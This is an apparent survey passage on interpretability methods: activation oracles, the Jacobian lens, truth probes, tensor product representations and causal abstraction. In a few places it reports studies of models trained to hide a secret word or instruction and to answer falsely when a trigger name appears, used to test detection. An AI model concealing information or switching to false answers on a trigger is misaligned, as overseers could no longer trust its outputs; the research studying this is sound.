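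They then used the oracles on models that had been changed by other training. Twenty of these models give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never state it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time when given vectors for a text that did not contain it, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. The difference was much smaller on a task where the model follows a secret encoded instruction, with the oracle scoring 59 percent and the earlier method 52 percent. On two of three such tasks, oracles also beat the best methods that only prompt the model.

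Another test used models that had learned invented biographies of 100 people. The text contained only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", and the oracle had to name her favourite food or sport. Oracles for three open models answered about 14 percent correctly on average, compared with 5 percent for untrained copies, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35 percent. When asked directly, the open models answered over 80 percent of the questions correctly. The oracles may have decoded the vectors poorly, or the vectors may not have contained most of the facts. A model can store a person's favourite food in its weights but not add it to the activation vector for her name until a question requires it.

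### Telling a reading from a guess

An oracle's correct answer can have little to do with what the model has computed. The oracle might reconstruct the text around the token and answer from that, which is called *text inversion*, or it might answer from what it learned in its own training. The biographies guard against text inversion because the answer never appears in the text. But Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrongly, and that they answer even when they have little evidence because they were not trained to express doubt.

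*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) found both problems. Given vectors from a model working on a logic puzzle with a missing piece of information, the oracle could not identify what was confusing the model. It did better at explaining why a model had switched lines of reasoning, but edits to the text suggested that its correct answers mostly repeated keywords near the token. On politically censored topics in Chinese models, the oracle's answers came mostly from its own knowledge. Oracles were more useful on tasks closer to their training, such as predicting nearby tokens, choosing among listed explanations, or detecting that someone had added a direction to the model's activations before the effect appeared in the model's text.

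The study recommends tests that rule out text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the text from the vectors, and comparisons with an oracle that receives no vectors. Suppose an oracle answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with the vectors and 45 without them, while an ordinary language model that sees only the surrounding text answers 57. The vectors add 15 correct answers, but 12 of those 15 could come from reconstructing the text. Another check would be to give the oracle vectors from a different text, since an answer that stays the same does not depend on the vectors.

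Better training has so far made little difference. *building better activation oracles* describes a revised version that was trained on text the model under study had written and was given vectors from more layers. Its developers call the gains in capability marginal, though they found the new oracles considerably more pleasant to use.

### The J-space

An oracle gives no account of how it gets from a vector to a sentence. The *Jacobian lens* uses a fixed formula instead, and its output is a ranked list of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and co-authors at Anthropic published in July 2026, defines it through the effect of an activation vector on what the model might say later:

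J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The fraction in the first line is a matrix that describes how a small change to the vector at layer ℓ and token t changes the last layer's vector at the same token or a later one, t′. The average runs over pairs of tokens in 1,000 texts, so it keeps what a direction generally makes the model more likely to say and removes effects specific to one text. In the second line, *norm* rescales the last vector, W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn that vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. The result is one direction for every token in the vocabulary.

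There are more tokens than units, so enough token directions could add up to almost any vector. The *J-space* is therefore limited to sums of a few directions, usually 25 at most, with positive strengths. Finding the part of a vector that lies in the J-space means searching for the small set of tokens whose directions add up to the closest match.

That part explains at most 10 percent of the variance of the activation vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, beyond what random directions explain, but changing it has large effects. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens although the word is not in the text. Exchanging the strengths of "spider" and "ant" changed the answer to 6. Similar exchanges produced the intended answer in 70 percent of 50 such questions.

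To test whether the J-space is special, the researchers built concept vectors without using the lens. They split each vector into parts inside and outside the J-space, then swapped each part separately. In one experiment the model named an item it had just thought of, such as a sport, and in another it answered two-step questions like the one about the spider.

| Part exchanged | Reported item changed | Two-step answer changed |
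|---|---|---|
| Inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Outside the J-space | 5% | 28% |

The inside part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the vectors' variance in the first experiment and about 10 to 15 percent in the second. Even the 28 percent depended mostly on the J-space, because it fell to 6 percent when the researchers held the relevant words' strengths at their original values.

Much of what the model does takes place outside the J-space. When it read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was among the top words in the lens. Swapping this for "French" changed its answer when it had to name the language, and changed the author it named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model continued text with a fixed line width, and the lens showed no numbers. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for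 numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long a line was, number words did appear in the J-space, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts along a curve, which suggests how a model can use a number that no word in the lens names.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to output. The model still classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage almost as well as before. On translation, summarization and multi-step questions, it did worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its performance on mathematics problems dropped less when it could write out its working.

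The lens's list of words recovers very little of the state but predicts the effects of some interventions well. Judging it by reconstruction error would be misleading, because it would look almost worthless. Treating it as a summary of everything the model is doing would be just as misleading, since a harmful habit could bypass the J-space as the line breaks do.

The lens also produces separate words rather than sentences, so a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related. A concept without a one-token name appears in pieces, such as "prompt" and "injection" for "prompt injection". Some readouts make no sense. Because the researchers built the lens from words the model could say, it could not have revealed a similar space for things that have no words. They think the lens gives an incomplete picture of the representations that the model uses for flexible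 reasoning.

Another result suggests that predicates might lose little information in a model's later layers. The researchers replaced a country's name at the model's input with a mixture of two countries and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the activation vector moved smoothly from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about 38 percent of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country and then switched sharply to the other. "The country is France" therefore discards the gradation in the early layers, but it describes most of the later states about as well as a number would.

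### What carries over to a new context

A *truth probe* classifies statements as true or false by reading an activation vector. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, tested whether such probes still work when a model gives false answers. They used 12 datasets to train models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. In the middle layers, linear probes usually still found the correct answer. This shows that the probes can keep working across one kind of change in context, from prompts that lead to true answers to prompts that lead to false ones.

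A probe may also fail on statements that change the topic or add "not", because it may have learned a predicate other than the intended one that happened to fit its training statements, such as "names a city and its country".

| Statement | True | Names a city and its country |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | no |

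The first two statements are not enough to determine which of the two predicates the probe has learned. A probe for the second predicate would be right about every ordinary statement of this kind, wrong about every negated one, and useless for statements about arithmetic. *How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024) notes that some methods train truth probes on statements labelled true or false while others use no labels, and that labels should help when truth is not the most prominent difference between the vectors. But labels do not solve the problem in the table, because both predicates give the first two statements the same labels. Only negated statements and statements on new topics can distinguish the predicates.

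Feng and colleagues' probes for foods and names were both almost perfect on the templates, but the food probe lost far more accuracy on the Spanish stories. So even within one layer of one model, directions for some kinds of item can generalize better than directions for others.

A direction can also be equally active in two contexts but have different effects. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about as often when the model continued a passage as when it named the passage's language, but swapping it out had an effect only when the model was naming the language. If a state's content depends on what it leads to, the same reading means something different in each task. The contrast was sharp, but the evidence is limited to eight passages.

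The absence of a word from the lens also doesn't show that the model lacks the information. In another experiment, the researchers put one of two questions before the same passage, and the question determined whether a part-of-speech label appeared in the lens. When asked to predict the next word, the model correctly produced an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When the model was asked what part of speech would come next, words such as "adjective" appeared in the lens at three positions in the passage.

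Examples in the prompt also change the readout. When the model read a list of 80 unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present in the lens at any point. When all 80 words came from one category, such as animals, nearly all of them were present after the model had read the first few, including animals it had not reached yet. One colour word after eight animals displaced most of the animals. A person who took each word in the lens as a predicate of the text would conclude that the text mentions a whale when it has mentioned only a shark. "The list seems to be about animals" is a better translation, but justifying it requires combining many readings.

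In long conversations, it is harder to tell whether the model's state has changed or whether a direction now means something different. Suppose a model plays a character who thinks the Earth is flat, and a truth probe's reading for "the Earth is round" falls. The model may now represent the statement as false within the story, or the direction may have started to track what the character would say. One could check the probe during the same conversation on facts unrelated to the character. If those readings stay correct, the direction has not stopped working altogether, but either explanation could still be right for the statement about the Earth.

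### New words for machine concepts

All these decoders produce words that people already use. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note that networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to people. They conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn, which they call the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*, and argue that interpretability can succeed only if this is true. People can understand a concept before they have a word for it, and a companion paper by Ayonrinde proposes teaching them machine concepts. In 2025 John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed coining new words for such concepts.

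One way to give a model a new word is to add a token to its vocabulary and train only that token's vector, keeping all the existing weights fixed. For example, the invented word "blick" could name the qualities that lead the model to rate an answer highly. Training would adjust the vector for "blick" until requests for a blick answer produced highly rated answers. People could then use the word in requests, read the results and gradually form an idea of what it means.

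But the word's intension would still be undetermined, just as the results for the tested animals fit both "feathered" and "has a beak or bill". If every blick answer in the training data is both short and polite, "blick" could mean "short" or "polite". Testing the model on a long, polite answer would show whether it applies the word there, but would leave untested cases open.

Successful use of "blick" would not show that the model had the concept before training, because training could produce any vector that has the right effect, including one that combines several existing tendencies. To connect "blick" with the model's ordinary processing, researchers would need to find a feature that is active when the model rates answers without seeing the word, and show that changing that feature changes the ratings. They could also repeat the training from different starting values, since two versions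 of the word might have the same effect on the training prompts but different effects on other prompts.

A new word would be most useful where people can already see what a set of examples has in common. For example, one added word would have replaced the whole formula for Mu and Andreas's vertical-rails unit. If people saw nothing in common among the pictures that activate a unit, they could still name the pattern, but they would have to run the network to find out whether the name applied to the next picture.

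## Replacing a network's vectors with role and filler formulas

Decoders turn an activation vector into words. One can also do the reverse, using a formula to predict the vector from an input's words and their positions, then substituting the prediction for the real vector. If the network still gives the right answers, the formula has captured what the network needed from the vector for that task. The formula has to record which word fills which position.

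### The binding problem and the tensor product

A plain sum of word vectors does not record word order. If "cats" is (2, 1) and "dogs" is (0, 3), the two nouns add up to (2, 4) in both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". A sum would also give the same vector for 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, and for "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P". The *binding problem* in cognitive science is the question of how a network, usually the brain, attaches each item to its position.

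A network could avoid the problem by using an unrelated direction for every combination, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object", but 50,000 words in 20 positions would need a million directions, and nothing learned about "cats" as a subject would help with "cats" as an object. In 1987, and at greater length in 1990, Smolensky proposed building each combination from two reusable parts. The *filler* is a vector for the item, and the *role* is a vector for its position. Their *tensor product*, written f ⊗ r, is a grid of each number in the filler multiplied by each number in the role. A *tensor product representation* is the sum of the grids for all the items.

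Let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Then cats ⊗ subject has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 0), and dogs ⊗ object has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 3). The two sentences now have different representations, even without the verb, which would need a third role.

| Sentence | Sum of the nouns | Sum of the tensor products |
|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | (2, 4) | rows (2, 0) and (1, 3) |
| dogs chase cats | (2, 4) | rows (0, 2) and (3, 1) |

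*Unbinding* recovers a role's filler from the grid. To find the subject, one multiplies the numbers in each row by the corresponding numbers in the subject role's vector and adds the products. For "cats chase dogs", the rows give 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2 and 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1, or (2, 1), the vector for "cats". For "dogs chase cats", the result is (0, 3), the vector for "dogs".

Overlapping roles can still be separated, just as overlapping directions can, by multiplying by a vector at right angles to all the other roles. Every role has a suitable vector as long as no role is a weighted sum of the others. Otherwise, unbinding is only approximate, though it can still be accurate.

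### Fitting the formula to a network

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks arrive at this format although nobody designed them to. Smolensky is one of the co-authors. Their method, DISCOVER, approximates a network's vector h with the formula

h ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

The matrix W turns the grid into a vector of the right length and accounts for any rotation or stretching of the space by the network. The vector b is the same for every input.

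The running example is a recurrent network that reverses lists of letters. Its encoder reads the letters one at a time and compresses them into a single vector, and its decoder writes out the reversed list from that vector. DISCOVER has four steps.

1. Train the network and freeze it.
2. Choose a *role scheme*, which is a rule for assigning a role to every letter.
3. Adjust the fillers, the roles, W and b until the formula's vectors are as close as possible to the encoder's, measured by squared error.
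4. Give the formula's vectors for new lists to the network's decoder, and count how often the whole output is correct.

Step 4 is the substitution test. Step 3 fits the formula without using the decoder, so a formula could match most of the vector and still fail the test because it misses the part the decoder depends on.

McCoy and colleagues compared five role schemes, shown here for the list Q M Z C.

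| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| Right-to-left | 4th from last | 3rd from last | 2nd from last | last |
| Bidirectional | 1st and 4th from last | 2nd and 3rd from last | 3rd and 2nd from last | 4th and last |
| Wickelroles (both neighbours) | start, M | Q, Z | M, C | Z, end |
| Bag-of-words | present | present | present | present |

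With bidirectional roles, the formula scored at least 99.98 percent for each of ten networks that reverse their input. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, as one might expect for a network that has to output the last letter first. Left-to-right roles and the bag-of-words scheme, which ignores order, did badly.

McCoy and colleagues then extended the test to four network designs and three tasks: copying, reversing, and interleaving, which turns Q M Z V R into Q R M V Z. One design was a transformer whose decoder could see only one of the encoder's vectors. An ordinary transformer keeps a vector for each letter, so it hardly needs to combine anything on these tasks. Bidirectional roles averaged more than 99 percent accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations and 97.3 percent in the other. Left-to-right roles generally suited copying, but neither left-to-right nor right-to-left roles worked for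 most of the interleaving networks. The bag-of-words scheme succeeded when they trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, which makes the original order irrelevant.

These failures show that the formula cannot fit just anything. Having more numbers to adjust does not explain its success either, since the 21 bidirectional roles always did better than the 729 Wickelroles. But bidirectional roles are also permissive. With left-to-right roles, replacing Q with V must change the vector for "Q S" in exactly the same way as the vector for "Q M Z". Bidirectional roles differ between lists of different lengths, so they require the same change only among lists of the same length. They can also reproduce either one-way scheme. A good score therefore shows that some role and filler formula fits the network, but not that the network uses those particular roles.

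### Sentences and lists in seven language models

A language model has no single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues used the vector at the full stop, because that is the earliest token at which the model has processed the whole sentence. They studied five layers in each of seven models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b.

They first trained a separate decoder to write out the sentence from the full stop's vector, to check that the vector contains the sentence. The decoder was always right for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". It was typically right for more than 85 percent of lists of three to five nouns, and for more than 50 percent of sentences with varied grammar, where one wrong word counted as a failure. They then gave the same decoder vectors from the formula.

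| Text before the full stop | Role schemes compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of nouns | Bidirectional, previous word, bag-of-words | Bidirectional roles did about as well as the real vectors |
| Subject, verb, object | Subject, verb, object | Always right |
| Sentences with varied grammar | Bidirectional, grammatical position, bag-of-words | Bidirectional roles did best, often better than the real vectors |

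Grammatical roles did worse than bidirectional roles on the varied sentences, so the vector at the full stop seems to encode mainly word order. Someone who expected a sentence's vector to contain its grammatical structure would have chosen the wrong roles, and the substitution test would have revealed the mistake.

In some cases, the decoder did much better with the formula's vectors than with the real ones. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reconstructed 96 percent of the varied sentences from the formula's vectors and 71 percent from the real ones. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real vectors have the role and filler structure in an imprecise form, and that the formula produces a clean version of it. This is plausible, since the decoder was trained only on the real vectors. But the formula's vectors are built from the sentence itself, so they can encode every word at full strength,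 including words that the real vector encodes too weakly to recover.

This experiment also doesn't show that the language models use the structure, because the decoder was a separate network.

### Four domains in GPT-OSS

McCoy and colleagues therefore ran GPT-OSS itself on the substituted vectors. They gave it six tasks in four domains that people have traditionally described with symbols.

- In arithmetic, it worked out expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3.
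- In logic, it chose the conclusion that follows from two premises about, for example, painters and gamblers.
- In coding, it predicted the output of a Python function applied to a short list.
- In language, it turned sentences into the passive, into the present tense or into questions.

For each of 25 layers, they fitted a formula to the vectors at every input token, except tokens in wording shared by all the prompts. They replaced all of these vectors at once with the formulas' outputs and let the model write its answer.

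They again compared five role schemes. In some, a token's vector contained only that token, while in others it also contained every earlier token, as one would expect if attention had copied information forward. The most detailed scheme gave each of these tokens a role that combined its own grammatical or mathematical position with that of the token whose vector stored it. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector at "helped" contained "spy" in the role "subject noun, as stored at the verb".

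This scheme did best on all six tasks. With the formula's vectors, GPT-OSS's average accuracy was at most 2.4 percentage points lower than with its own, and the gap was largest in arithmetic. With its own vectors, the model scored 76 percent on the logic task, 94 percent on passives and over 96 percent on the rest. Accuracy counts only correct answers, so it does not show whether the model makes the same mistakes with both sets of vectors.

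The formula also leaves most of the computation unexplained. It adds a separate contribution for each number in an arithmetic problem, so it has no term for the product of −6 and 3, and GPT-OSS has to compute that product from the substituted vectors. The formula doesn't explain how the network builds its vectors either. A standard network usually has no step that multiplies a filler by a role, and McCoy and colleagues claim only that the finished vectors look as if they were built that way.

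Somebody also has to propose the roles. McCoy and colleagues deliberately chose tasks for which they could guess what the model must represent, so that they could concentrate on how it does so. In 2020, Soulos and others used a version of the method that finds roles automatically in a small recurrent network. Nobody has a complete list of roles for ordinary text, so the method would probably have to find them there too.

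### Moving "clever" from subject to object

If a vector is a sum of bound pairs, one can edit a single pair without changing the others. In the "cats chase dogs" example, changing the subject to "dogs" means subtracting cats ⊗ subject and adding dogs ⊗ subject. The rows change from (2, 0) and (1, 3) to (0, 0) and (3, 3), which represents "dogs chase dogs".

The same operation can keep the word and change its role. To turn "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" into "the doctor helped the clever lawyer", one subtracts the vector for "clever" as the subject's adjective and adds the vector for "clever" as the object's adjective:

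h′ = h − v(clever, subject adjective) + v(clever, object adjective)

Here v(clever, subject adjective) is W applied to the tensor product of the filler "clever" and the role "subject adjective". The edit usually changes every unit a little, so it does not require any single unit to stand for "clever".

In GPT-OSS, the edit has to cover many vectors because the formula stores traces of "clever" at the tokens after it. McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit across the six tasks, and on average the model answered as if it had read the edited input 90.3 percent of the time.

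| Edit | Answers that changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Replace one number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Change which function the code calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |

Most of the edits in the table scored above the overall average, so some of the other edits must have worked less well. Moving a relative clause is the most impressive case, because the clause may move from a singular noun to a plural one, and the model then has to change a verb to match.

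Editing only the vectors at the word in question still worked almost as well for replacing a word, but worked much less often for moving one. So a word's identity is stored mostly at its own token, while information about structure is spread over many tokens. A label for the vector at "clever" might correctly name the word but would miss much of what the model stores about its position.

On passives and present-tense sentences, McCoy and colleagues also found that edits usually succeeded when they respected the sentence's structure and usually failed when they respected only its word order. The model therefore uses more than word order when it does a grammatical task, though the full stop may still store mainly word order. GPT-OSS would have had to learn any record of word order, because it adds no position vector to its residual stream.

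### Pairings left out of the fitting

A good fit does not by itself show that a network builds combinations out of reusable parts. If every filler and every role has its own unit, the tensor product of "cats" and "subject" is a grid with a single 1 in it, and W can turn that 1 into any vector. The formula would therefore fit equally well if the network used an unrelated direction for every combination.

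To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues left some pairings out of the data used to fit the formula, such as the letter C in third position. The formula then had to construct the vector for that pairing from what it had learned about C in other positions and other letters in third position. If the network used an unrelated direction for each pairing, the constructed vector would be wrong. They confirmed this reasoning on networks whose codes they had written by hand, where the formula extended to new pairings only when the code had reusable parts.

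The baseline for comparison was a generous form of guessing. In a six-letter list with three unfamiliar pairings, a guesser who knows all six letters and the places of the three familiar ones can arrange the other three in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, so the chance of being right is one in six. The chance is 1/n! for n unfamiliar pairings. The formula did clearly better than this baseline for all seven language models' full stops, for every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic, and for every small network except the ordinary transformer that interleaved letters. Results for some of the small networks varied a lot between runs. Fitting the formula also required an extra penalty that the other experiments did not use.

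This is the best evidence for role and filler structure rather than a long list of separate features. It does not show that the networks can handle new combinations, because their training had included all the pairings. McCoy and colleagues note that networks often do badly on new combinations. In a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen, networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject made many errors when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may lead a network to represent familiar combinations systematically without giving it a general procedure for new ones. This is relevant to the systematicity debate because a network's representational format can be systematic even when its behaviour is not.

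### Four methods from one formula

If activation vectors have this role and filler form, one can predict what several common interpretability methods will find. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) used a fitted formula to construct analogies, probes, sparse autoencoders and activation patches, and compared each with the usual version. All their sentences followed the template "the *subject* will *verb* the *object*", with 77 occupations and five verbs. They tested three embedding models, which are trained to turn a whole text into one vector, and three language models, for which they used the last layer's vector at the full stop.

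| Model | Type | Variance explained by the formula | Variance explained by the constructed autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Embedding | 94% | 93% |
| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding | 92% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding | 90% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | Language | 71% | 99% |
| OLMo-2-13B | Language | 64% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language | 74% | 98% |

The formula fits the language models much less closely. Zhang and McCoy suggest that this is because nobody trained the full stop's vector to summarise a sentence. The sentences share a fixed template and differ in only three words, so if the fitting went well, whatever a sum of three contributions misses must come from how the words affect one another. A quarter to a third of the variance in the language models may therefore come from something like Smolensky's coffee patterns, which change with their context.

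*Analogies* follow from the sum. Changing the subject from "cats" to "dogs" adds the rows (−2, 0) and (2, 0) whatever the object is, so the same displacement should work in every sentence. Zhang and McCoy calculated displacements from the formula, and these gave the right sentence at least as often as displacements measured between real vectors. Unlike a well-known earlier test, theirs kept the starting sentence among the possible answers.

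A *probe* for the subject can be written down without training. The probe undoes W, unbinds the subject role and compares the result with each noun's filler. In the example with cats and dogs, unbinding gives (2, 1), which scores 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 against "cats" and 2 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3 against "dogs". Undoing W is approximate, because the grid usually has more numbers than the vector.

In Qwen3-8B, the constructed probes identified 99.7 percent of subjects and 98.3 percent of objects, while trained probes identified 99.9 percent of both. The gap was larger for subjects in ModernBERT, where the constructed probes identified 90 percent and the trained probes 99 percent. The subject and object probes use the same fillers, so their success suggests that these models store a noun in much the same way in both positions.

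The constructed *sparse autoencoder* has one entry for each pairing, such as "linguist as subject", for a total of 77 + 77 + 5 = 159. It rebuilds the language models' vectors far better than the formula does. But it takes the strength of each entry from the real vector, whereas the formula treats a pairing as either present or absent. Its success therefore does not mean that the formula accounts for the missing variance. The entries' labels would also not show that "linguist as subject" and "linguist as object" share a filler.

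*Activation patching*, a kind of interchange intervention, copies a vector from one prompt into another. The first sentence of each prompt stated who would see the student, and the model had to complete "the student will be seen by the". Zhang and McCoy calculated the difference between the vectors for a prompt about a linguist and one about an actor, instead of running the model on both. The effects of these patches correlated with those of ordinary patches at over 0.999 across layers and tokens in all three language models.

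The analogies and patches are weaker evidence for binding than they appear, since they need only a fixed vector for each pairing and would work equally well if those vectors pointed in unrelated directions. Zhang and McCoy's test with missing pairings is more informative. They left out seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects, and the average variance explained in the embedding models fell only from 97 to 95 percent. They did not report this test for the language models, where the fit was already worse.

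### Rival binding schemes

Tensor products are one of several ways to bind vectors, and *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys the alternatives. The simplest is *additive matrix binding*, which multiplies the vector in each position by a different matrix and adds the results. Suppose the subject's matrix leaves its vector unchanged and the object's matrix swaps its vector's two numbers. "Cats chase dogs" becomes (2, 1) + (3, 0) = (5, 1), and "dogs chase cats" becomes (0, 3) + (1, 2) = (1, 5). The result has only as many numbers as a single word's vector. The method also resembles what a transformer does when an attention head multiplies an earlier token's vector by a matrix and adds it to the current one.

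Tony Plate's *holographic reduced representations* use circular convolution to compress the tensor product into a vector of the original length. Ross Gayler's *multiply-add-permute* and Pentti Kanerva's *binary spatter codes* are other well-known schemes. One binary version shuffles the digits of one vector, then writes 1 where they differ from the other vector's digits and 0 where they agree.

DISCOVER cannot distinguish between these schemes. In the example with matrices, W can leave the grid's first column unchanged and swap the numbers in its second, which reproduces additive matrix binding exactly. McCoy and colleagues report that all the major schemes in this family are special cases of their formula, and do not claim that networks use any particular one. This makes the formula widely applicable, but it weakens the claim that networks use tensor products specifically. The experiments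 support the more general idea of roles and fillers.

Other schemes link separate tokens. A token could store a *pointer*, the position of a related token, or two tokens could share an *identifier*, like the tags that Feng and colleagues found on names and their attributes. An identifier need not mean anything outside its own text, so a sparse autoencoder might find no stable feature for it. A role and filler formula could describe such tags only if they followed a rule the experimenter knew, such as the order in which people are mentioned.

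Wattenberg and Viégas also explain how binding could mislead a search for features. If a network adds each token's vector to a transformed copy of the previous token's, a dictionary may contain two directions for "toxic", one for the current word and one for the word before. They call the second an *echo* feature. A probe might detect toxic text using the echo, even if changing the model's output required the original direction. The best direction for detecting a property would then differ from the best one for controlling it. With tensor products, 1,000 features could form a million pairs, many of which would be too rare for a dictionary to learn. These were conjectures, and in 2024 the evidence that networks used tensor-like binding was mixed. McCoy and others had found it in small recurrent networks, but a study of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, had largely negative results.

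### Between eliminating and implementing symbols

McCoy and colleagues place their results between two positions in the debate about symbols. *Eliminativists* hold that the success of neural networks makes symbols unnecessary in a theory of the mind, except perhaps as a rough summary. *Implementationalists* hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by containing one. McCoy and colleagues prefer *limitivism*, which Smolensky proposed in 1988. On this view, networks approach a symbol system in some limit, but real networks only approximate one.

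The edits are evidence against strict eliminativism, because changing one symbol in the formula usually changes the model's answer to match. McCoy and colleagues take the 10 percent of edits that fail as a sign that GPT-OSS does not treat these symbols exactly as a symbol system would. But a badly chosen role scheme would also cause failures, so some of them may come from the formula rather than from how the network treats symbols.

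They allow that the network's departures from the formula may be noise, but they think it more likely that some are useful. A language model has to combine strict structure with loose statistical associations, and a purely symbolic code might handle only the structure. Calling the departures noise would also be odd, because a model gives essentially the same vector every time it reads the same sentence. The departures must therefore depend on something in the text, even if no one has identified it.

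The experiments are also least likely to show where symbols fail, because a short program could solve all of these tasks. Each word in the formula is either fully present or absent, so the formula cannot represent a graded value such as the penguin's 0.55. Smolensky's framework allows weighted mixtures of fillers and roles, but McCoy and colleagues have not yet fitted such mixtures to a language model.

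The evidence that networks approximate a symbol system is better than the evidence that they approach one in a limit. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether the limit concerns the amount of training, the size of the network, its numerical precision or something else. Their experiments use fully trained networks. Fitting the formula at several stages of training would show whether a network's departures from the formula shrink as it improves, as limitivism would predict if the limit concerns training.

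## Matching symbolic variables to networks by intervention

A role and filler formula describes what a vector contains, but GPT-OSS still had to do the arithmetic. *Causal abstraction* starts from the computation instead. A researcher writes a short program that could solve the task, then tests whether changing part of the network affects the answer in the same way as changing one of the program's variables.

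### Interchange interventions

Take a network that adds three numbers, and suppose it does so in two steps:

S = a + b

answer = S + c

On the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. On (4, 5, 6), S is 9. An *interchange intervention* takes the value that a variable has on one input, the *source*, and inserts it into the run on another input, the *base*. Inserting S = 9 into the run on (1, 2, 3) changes the program's output to 9 + 3 = 12. To test the network, the researcher picks the part of an activation vector that might store S, copies its contents from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3), and lets the network finish. If that part stores S, the network should also output 12, which is wrong for both inputs.

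With this pair of inputs, though, an output of 12 doesn't show which sum the network computed first. Copying b + c from the source would also give 12 (1 + 11), as would copying a + c (10 + 2). The source (4, 5, 9) is more useful, because copying a + b still gives 12 while copying either of the other sums gives 15. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of pairs on which the network and the program give the same answer.

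Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general condition as

τ(Run(network after i)) = Run(program after ω(i))

Here τ translates states of the network into states of the program, and ω translates an intervention i on the network into one on the program. Intervening on the network and then translating the resulting state must give the same program state as translating the intervention and running the program with it.

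One example is a small network that takes two pairs of items and computes whether the items match in both pairs or in neither. For inputs of 0 or 1, two of its units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁).

| First pair | The two units | "The first two are the same" |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | true |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | true |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | false |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | false |

The predicate is true when the two units are equal. It discards which item was larger, but the next layer gives both units the same outgoing weights, so this difference does not affect the answer. The cut through the bird unit's values also discarded a difference, but a later unit depended on that one. A predicate can therefore discard part of a state without losing anything the computation uses, and interventions can show whether the discarded part matters.

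### Distributed alignment search

A trained network usually spreads a variable over many units. Suppose a layer with two units stores S along the direction (0.8, 0.6) and c along (−0.6, 0.8), and later layers add S and c.

| State | S | c | Activation vector | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 3 | (0.6, 4.2) | 6 |
| Source, (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 6 | (3.6, 10.2) | 15 |
| Base with the source's first unit | 5.4 | 1.2 | (3.6, 4.2) | 6.6 |
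| Base with the source's second unit | 6.6 | 7.8 | (0.6, 10.2) | 14.4 |
| Base with the source's value along the S direction | 9 | 3 | (5.4, 7.8) | 12 |

Copying either unit changes both variables, and only copying along the S direction gives 12. *Distributed alignment search* finds such directions by training.

1. Multiply the base and source vectors by a rotation matrix R, which expresses them along new axes.
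2. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
3. Rotate the result back and let the network finish.
4. Adjust R so that the network's answer moves towards the program's answer for the same interchange.

The researcher keeps the network's own weights fixed and measures the accuracy on new pairs. McCoy and colleagues calculated their edits from a formula, and Engels and colleagues located the circle of days with a probe. Distributed alignment search instead selects a subspace by how well the interventions succeed. It needs a program to supply the target answers, so it can find only variables that someone has already proposed.

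Geiger and others used interventions to look for a program's variables in a network trained to compare two pairs of items. No groups of units matched the variables, but directions found by rotating the network's activation space did.

### Price tags in Alpaca

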